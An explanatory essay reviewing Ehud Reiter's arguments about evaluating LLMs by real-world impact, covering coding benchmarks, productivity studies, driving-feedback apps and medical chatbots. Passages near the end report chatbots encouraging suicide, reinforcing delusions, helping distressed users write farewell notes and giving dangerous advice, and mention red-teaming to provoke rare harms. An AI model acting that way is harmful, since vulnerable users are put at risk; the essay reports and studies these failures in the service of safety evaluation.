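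For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of the original projects to review solutions by five models and by humans without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers rejected 32% of the human solutions that the projects had accepted. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the models' solutions that passed the tests. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 issues and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, but the maintainers accepted barely more of Opus's solutions, so the higher score brought little gain to the people who would have used the code.

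Maintainers also accepted more of the models' code over the period, and METR doesn't conclude that benchmarks are useless. The models had only one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would revise the code after a review. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since then.

In an August 2025 talk also called *We Should Evaluate Real-World Impact*, Reiter relied on another METR study, a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers were 19% slower with AI, although they believed it had helped them. He concluded that benchmarks don't predict real-world utility, but one trial is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three randomised experiments with 4,867 developers and found that AI increased completed tasks by 26%, with a standard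 error of ten percentage points. Reiter himself says that METR's trial covered only one setting and that researchers should pool studies from many.

Two other studies from 2026 found bigger gains, and also where they shrink. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told staff to use AI to double their pull requests (proposed code changes). Ten months later, the average had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The researchers compared each developer with colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months, and attributed a 1.5-fold increase to AI. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase also came from AI, for instance through better models that reached everyone at once.

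The new pull requests were larger than the old ones, and the share that developers later reversed didn't rise, so the staff don't seem to have gamed the target. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. This company's experience shows that Goodhart's law can be a problem for impact evaluation, although Reiter writes that it is not, since such evaluation measures the KPIs that people care about. Managers cared about productivity but counted pull requests, and that count didn't reflect the decline in human review.

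*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of code changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

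Demirer and colleagues explain this with an economic model in which software needs both code and human work, such as reviewing, and neither can easily replace the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows the effect. Let X be the amount of code and H the amount of human work, both starting at 1. With their estimate of how poorly one substitutes for the other (an elasticity of 0.25), output is

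Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If AI multiplies the code by 2.8 and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, it would rise by only 26%. A benchmark that measures how well a model writes code measures X.

Both studies measured commits and releases rather than benchmark scores, so neither tests Reiter's claim directly. Demirer and colleagues found that gains grew with each generation of tools and followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that better models helped more. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after three launches, but few developers were working without AI by then, so the comparison is weak. A higher score seems to be a reasonable sign that a tool has improved, but a poor guide to how much its users will gain.

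### Apps for safer driving

A system can also be useful without a leading model. *Encouraging safer driving with NLG apps* (Reiter, 2025) describes two apps by Reiter's PhD students Jawwad Baig and Iniakpokeikiye Thompson. Both detect unsafe driving, such as harsh braking, and send the driver written feedback afterwards. In Baig's app for the UK, fixed rules select the incidents and advice, and GPT-3.5, a model from the first ChatGPT era, only rewords them.

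*One Feedback System Does Not Fit All* (Thompson, Baig and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. Baig monitored 30 drivers for four weeks without reports, five weeks with them and three weeks after the reports stopped. Unsafe events per 100 kilometres fell from about 43 to 23, a drop of 47%, and then to 15. Among Thompson's 54 drivers in Nigeria, events per kilometre fell from 1.44 to 1.16, a drop of 19%. The two apps count different events, so these figures don't show that Baig's UK app works better.

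Neither study had a control group. In the UK, the rate of unsafe events kept falling after the reports stopped. The drivers may have formed good habits, or something other than the reports may have been lowering the rate all along. People who used the Nigerian app more didn't improve more. Both studies also counted unsafe events only over weeks or months, and Reiter warns that health interventions often lose their effect over time.

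A trial by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) in the United States included drivers who received no feedback. AAA reports that speeding fell by up to 13% and hard braking by up to 21% in the groups that received feedback, while use of handheld phones didn't change. This makes it more plausible that feedback works, but the drivers in those groups could also earn money. When asked what had helped them change, 67% named the money and 54% the weekly text messages.

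### The case for cheaper tests

One reader who commented on Reiter's 2023 post argued that metrics were always meant as a practical proxy for real-world impact, since a trial with enough participants is almost never feasible. A long trial adds relatively little to the years it takes to develop a new drug, but an LLM can behave differently after someone rewrites a prompt, and no one can run a trial for every prompt.

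Speed has become a stronger argument for automatic scoring since then. Anthropic released three major models between September 2025 and February 2026, during the study by He and colleagues. A seven-month study like Moramarco's could have started with one model and ended three releases later. METR's *Research Update* (2025) points out that automatic scoring makes it easy to test each new system. Automatic scoring also lets researchers give every system the same problems. In a deployment, different systems usually have different users. A trial comparing five models would need five groups, each large enough to detect a difference that may be small.

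Reiter replied to the reader that we don't know whether the proxy works. Medical researchers can check their surrogates against studies of real outcomes, but language technology researchers have too few impact studies to do this. He doesn't object to companies choosing prompts by quick tests, but thinks that people who claim to do science should accept that some experiments are expensive. The reader responded that a company that picks the prompt with the best sales is already measuring real-world utility, perhaps more scientifically than a metric would.

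In the 2026 article, Reiter says that he doesn't expect an impact evaluation in every paper. Theoretical work, early experiments and position papers don't need one. He wants enough of the papers that propose systems for real use to include one so that the field can learn which approaches help people. This modest request answers most of the objection about cost, since a few expensive studies could calibrate many cheap tests. It answers the objection about speed less well, because BLEU's agreement with human judges changed greatly from one year's translation contest to the next, and a benchmark that predicted usefulness for one generation of LLMs might likewise fail for the next.

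Researchers also need a partner who will deploy the system and let them publish the results. Companies can deploy systems more easily, which may be why 32 of the 45 studies in Reiter's survey came from Industry Tracks. Customers also have reason to ask for evidence. Someone who assesses AI for part of the UK's National Health Service told Reiter that the lack of proper trials is a major barrier to using AI there.

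## Where Reiter thinks LLMs can be trusted

Reiter mostly criticizes how researchers test LLMs, and he sees good uses for the models. In August 2020, he suspected that GPT-3 would have little effect on NLG outside a few niches. By April 2023, he saw a lot of potential for ChatGPT in healthcare, provided that people focused on real uses and stopped debating whether it was better than a doctor. Much of his later writing about when to trust an LLM concerns health.

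### The limits of 2023

In *What LLMs cannot do*, Reiter described several tasks that LLMs did badly in December 2023. One was to work out which combinations of objects make a machine light up and play music. Young children did this much better than the models, which sometimes solved it by finding the answer in a published psychology paper. In another task, GPT-4 had to count the letters in a row of i's. It was much more likely to be right when there were 30 than when there were 29, because "30" is far more common on the internet. The GAIA benchmark included a question about which city some Vietnamese insect specimens had ended up in. LLMs struggled with it, though a person could find the answer in a catalogue's title within a few minutes.

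Most of these limits no longer apply. The leading models can now search the web and run code, so they can find the catalogue and count the letters exactly. Reiter also suggested that LLMs were superb at finding existing answers but struggled with many types of reasoning. Recent mathematics has made that view outdated, since Astra could not have found its non-sofic group in published work. His warning against assuming that an LLM's abilities match human ones has held up better. A person who can count 30 letters can also count 29, but the same couldn't be assumed of GPT-4.

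Reiter concluded that if people and LLMs are good at different things, a team of both should be able to do things that neither can do alone. He wrote that he had seen this many times, including in medicine.

### Help with writing, less help with decisions

In August 2025, Reiter (2025) recommended a meta-analysis on Bluesky. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. It did 0.27 worse on decision tasks but 0.19 better on tasks that involved creating content. Reiter said this didn't surprise him, and gave report writing as an example of creating content.

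The gain comes from only 34 of the 370 results and isn't statistically significant, so the analysis is better evidence against joint decisions than for joint writing. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations of people and AI tended to gain when people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. The experiments predate today's models, but if the pattern still holds, a human check could make more decisions worse as AI improves. That would be a problem for anyone who relies on such checks for safety.

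Clinicians also seem to use AI more for writing than for diagnosis. In *Most common uses of AI in Healthcare* (October 2025), Reiter concluded that the most common use overall was probably members of the public asking chatbots about their health. In an Australian survey, 10% of people had used ChatGPT for this in the previous six months, and another 40% said they might. Among clinicians, the most common use was probably scribes, which draft notes of consultations. He saw no widespread use of AI to help doctors reach a diagnosis, although researchers had been building such systems for 70 years. Even in radiology, which accounts for 76% of the AI medical devices approved in the United States, the products he discussed help staff position patients or improve images rather than make diagnoses.

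Keith Trnka, who used to lead machine learning at an American telehealth company, offered an explanation in a comment on the post. He said that diagnosis was usually quick and easy once clinicians had the relevant information, and that the hard part was getting it from the patient.

Reiter doesn't count popularity as evidence that a tool helps, and he has since become less enthusiastic about scribes. In *AI for Healthcare*, Reiter (2026) compares Moramarco's 9% saving in writing time from 2022 with a 2025 study in which the best scribe saved 9.5%. LLMs had improved greatly in between, but doctors still had to check every note. If doctors spend a tenth of their time writing reports, a 9% saving frees less than 1% of their working time, or about four minutes in an eight-hour day. Even the 20% saving in another 2025 study would free only about ten minutes. Reiter thinks hospitals would probably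 save more time by sending doctors fewer useless emails.

He now puts more hope in tools for patients. In January 2025, *Vision AI personal health assistants* listed projects in Reiter's group that help people live more healthily, manage chronic conditions at home and understand medical data. A year later, *Lets use AI to help people manage illness* (Reiter, 2026) described one of them, an app called ASICA for people who have had melanoma, a skin cancer. These patients should regularly photograph their skin for clinicians to check, but many don't, or send useless pictures. ASICA checks the quality of each picture, and an LLM chatbot collects background information and gives advice on monitoring. The app deliberately doesn't diagnose. Reiter's team planned to begin testing it with patients in March 2026.

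ASICA leaves the decision to a clinician and uses AI for the part Trnka found hard. General chatbots have no such restriction, and far more people use them. OpenAI says 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week.

### When real people ask the questions

Reiter's favourite evidence on such chatbots is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what condition might be responsible and what to do next. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used any source they liked.

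When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the LLMs, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. The chatbots also did better with users played by LLMs than with people, so the simulation did not predict the problem.

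Reiter attributes the gap to real people getting confused, forgetting things and misunderstanding. Gary Marcus puts some of the blame on the models. In *Please don’t trust your chatbot for medical advice*, he argues that neither side asks the right questions, because patients don't know how to guide an LLM and LLMs can't conduct a clinical interview. If Marcus is right, developers could narrow the gap by training models to ask better questions.

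AIhub's *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) describes a 61-point fall in accuracy of this kind as the drop from evaluation to deployment. That overstates what the trial measured. The participants were healthy people acting out scenarios, and someone with real ear pain may describe it better or worse than someone working from a script. The gap was also much smaller, at about 12 points, for choosing the next step, which matters more to a patient's health. The models are also old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), so the trial is little evidence of how well a current model would draw information out of a confused user. It is much better evidence that researchers can't assume a simulated user behaves like a real one.

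Newer systems do ask questions. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80%, against 47% for physicians. The comparison is fairer to physicians than Microsoft's earlier test, which barred them from using reference materials (*The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, June 2025).

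This is a harder test than giving a model the whole case, and the margins are too large to dismiss. It shows that an AI can choose good questions and tests, and reason well from the results. It can't show what happens when a patient has forgotten which tablets they take, and the physicians couldn't examine anyone or notice that a patient looked frightened. Bean and Payne's team tested how people talk with the models, but used weaker models and didn't compare them with doctors. The two results are compatible, and neither shows how MAI-DxO would do with the public.

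Reiter writes that such an evaluation should ideally involve real patients asking about their own health problems. He cites a feasibility study by Brodeur and colleagues (2026), which tested whether a conversational diagnostic AI could work in a primary care clinic. Real patients get confused and leave out details in ways that a simulation doesn't capture. To learn whether the AI improves patients' health, though, researchers would need to compare patients who used it with similar patients who didn't, and follow both groups for long enough to see a difference.

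### True statements that a doctor would not make

Accurate information can still be the wrong thing to tell a patient. In *Texts can be accurate but still not appropriate*, Reiter (2023) showed a doctor example answers from a paper on Med-PaLM, Google's medical LLM. When asked how to tell whether ear pain is serious, the model listed infections and earwax, then added that ear pain can be a sign of a brain tumour or a stroke. The doctor said she would never mention these because they would terrify patients, nearly always needlessly. She saw nothing wrong with telling people to see a doctor if the pain persisted.

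Google's team had asked a panel of clinicians to rate answers on 12 criteria. Only one of these, "inappropriate/incorrect content", covered the doctor's objection, and it lumped two faults together. It was also the criterion on which Med-PaLM did worst. Reiter was bothered that the paper presented this answer without mentioning the objection.

One doctor's reaction isn't enough to establish what a chatbot should say. Another doctor might want patients to know about rare but serious causes, and the same answer sensibly told people with facial weakness to seek help. But such a disagreement supports Reiter's point that appropriateness, meaning whether a text suits its reader and situation, needs its own evaluation, because a fact-checker would pass the answer whichever doctor was right.

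Other examples come from his own group. His student Simone Balloccu added dietary suggestions to an app, but removed them after a diabetic man in the pilot study pointed out that they were dangerous for him. In *NLG texts should not upset people* (2023), Reiter worries that accurate feedback on someone's health, education or behaviour can make them feel bad about themselves. This can also defeat the purpose of the text, since a smoker who feels criticised may stop reading.

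True statements can also mislead. In January 2023, a system could truthfully have reported that Tesla's shares had quadrupled in three years, or that they had lost two thirds of their value in one. An investor who read only the first statement would be misled. Reiter (2025) argues in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* that any statement that leads the reader to believe something untrue is a hallucination, even if it is literally true. Most researchers use the word only for false statements and treat hallucination as a yes-or-no property.

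He also wants them to consider how severe each error is. If a consultation summary wrongly says that the patient was vomiting, a doctor may give the wrong treatment, but probably nothing will happen if it wrongly says that the patient's wife was. Suppose system A makes ten errors in a hundred summaries, one of them critical, while system B makes five, three of them critical. A hospital should choose A even though B has the lower hallucination rate.

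Some cases have no clear answer, such as whether an attraction 10 km away is "close". Basketball fans disagreed about whether one sentence was true because some thought a "frontcourt" had two players and others three. In November 2025, Reiter added that when his group asks experts whether one thing makes another more likely, they often reply that it depends on the context or that nobody knows yet. His broad definition makes this problem worse, because annotators must agree on what a reader would infer as well as on the facts. It is still the better definition for patients, because a false belief can harm them however they acquired it. A researcher who reports a single hallucination rate should at least say which errors it includes and how serious they were.

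### One harmful answer in a thousand

Reiter was worried about rare harms before ChatGPT existed. In *Could NLG systems injure or even kill people?* (2020), he recalled SkillSum, a system that told adults about problems with their reading and arithmetic and how these might affect their career plans. His team tested it on 230 college students. Most found it useful, but two became upset, and one cried. Tutors were there to comfort them. Reiter asked what might have happened if someone who was already suicidal had read such a report alone.

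In 2024, Reiter wrote that an LLM can produce excellent texts 99% of the time and poor ones 1% of the time, and that nobody can predict when it will fail. He called this a "blocker" for many valuable uses of LLMs. In his 2026 survey, he says that even a 0.1% rate of harmful outputs would be unacceptable in a medical LLM.

A failure rate of 0.1% hardly affects an average score. If a harmless answer scores 1 and a harmful one 0, the model averages 0.999. But if each of ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users asked one question, 230,000 people would receive a harmful answer every week at that rate. The 0.1% rate is only an illustration, since nobody outside the company knows the real one.

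A small test would probably miss the problem. If 0.1% of answers are harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful answer among n randomly chosen answers is 0.999ⁿ, which is 90% for 100 answers and 37% for 1,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a researcher would need about 3,000 answers, and clinicians would have to read them all. If the rate were 0.01%, they would have to read about 30,000.

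Whether 0.1% is unacceptable also depends on the alternative. Doctors and search engines give harmful advice too, and many people who ask a chatbot have no doctor to ask. A chatbot that harms one user in a thousand but gets several others to hospital in time may save lives overall. Reiter doesn't make this comparison. His figure is more useful as a reason to look for rare failures than as a limit that every medical system must meet.

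Researchers can look for rare bad behaviour without reading every output. Red teams try to provoke it, though Reiter notes that they may not find every problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses statistics to estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if the likelihood is tiny, and tracks how the highest of these estimates grows as more prompts are added. Extending that trend gives a forecast for up to a thousand times more prompts than the researchers tried. The forecast only applies to prompts like those tested, so it won't represent public use if testers write clear questions and the public writes confused ones.

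### Chatbots, suicide and the safety community

For this reason, Reiter expects safety to become one of the main subjects of evaluation research by 2036, and thinks evaluating it will almost certainly require monitoring of systems already in use. He argues that safety matters to everyone who uses a model, while average performance mainly interests developers. His examples of harm include chatbots that encourage suicide or give dangerous medical advice, and models that help hackers or terrorists.

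On 10 November 2025, after the BBC interviewed a mother whose teenage son had killed himself, Reiter wrote on Bluesky that the AI safety community, and the UK's AI Security Institute in particular, "seem to have little interest in this", which he called very disappointing. In August, the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) had similarly criticised work on making models generically safe for overlooking how AI products affect consumers today.

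The institute's priorities partly reflect its remit. When the British government renamed it in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", it told the institute to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A chatbot that deepens a lonely teenager's despair doesn't fit neatly into that list, but the institute hasn't ignored the subject. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published a month after Reiter's post, it said that about a third of the people it surveyed in the UK had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year.

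A government institute also has good reason to put catastrophic risks first. An engineered pandemic could kill millions of people, and recalling a product afterwards would not reverse the harm. Testing for weapons knowledge requires secret information and access to unreleased models, which few other organisations have. Courts, medical regulators and journalists can already act on harm to individual users, but only in the cases they hear about. Deaths linked to chatbots have already happened, whereas the chance of a catastrophe is very uncertain. The case for putting catastrophic risks first is therefore stronger for one institute than for a whole research community.

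Safety researchers have done more work on suicide since Reiter's post. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, presented at a conference on safe and ethical AI, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo-2-32b, an open model, became less likely to invite further conversation as a user showed more signs of risk. Clinical best practice is to do the opposite. Someone in distress may feel dismissed by such a reply even if every word is harmless, so a search for dangerous statements would miss this failure.

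Axios' *Study* (2026) reports more encouraging results from Transluce, a nonprofit that simulated more than 50,000 conversations. Leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to explicitly encourage suicide or to reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Because the users were simulated, both findings need checking against real conversations.

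Companies hold those conversations and treat them as commercially sensitive. Reiter (2026) wrote in April that chatbots are usually safe but in a few cases can harm people, particularly their mental health, and that the evidence is limited. He suggested that governments legally require companies to report safety problems and to make it easy for users to report them, perhaps by extending existing product safety rules. Reports alone wouldn't give a failure rate, because many users would never report a problem and nobody would know how many conversations had gone well. To make it possible to estimate that rate, companies would also have to let independent researchers examine a random sample of conversations, with users' privacy protected.
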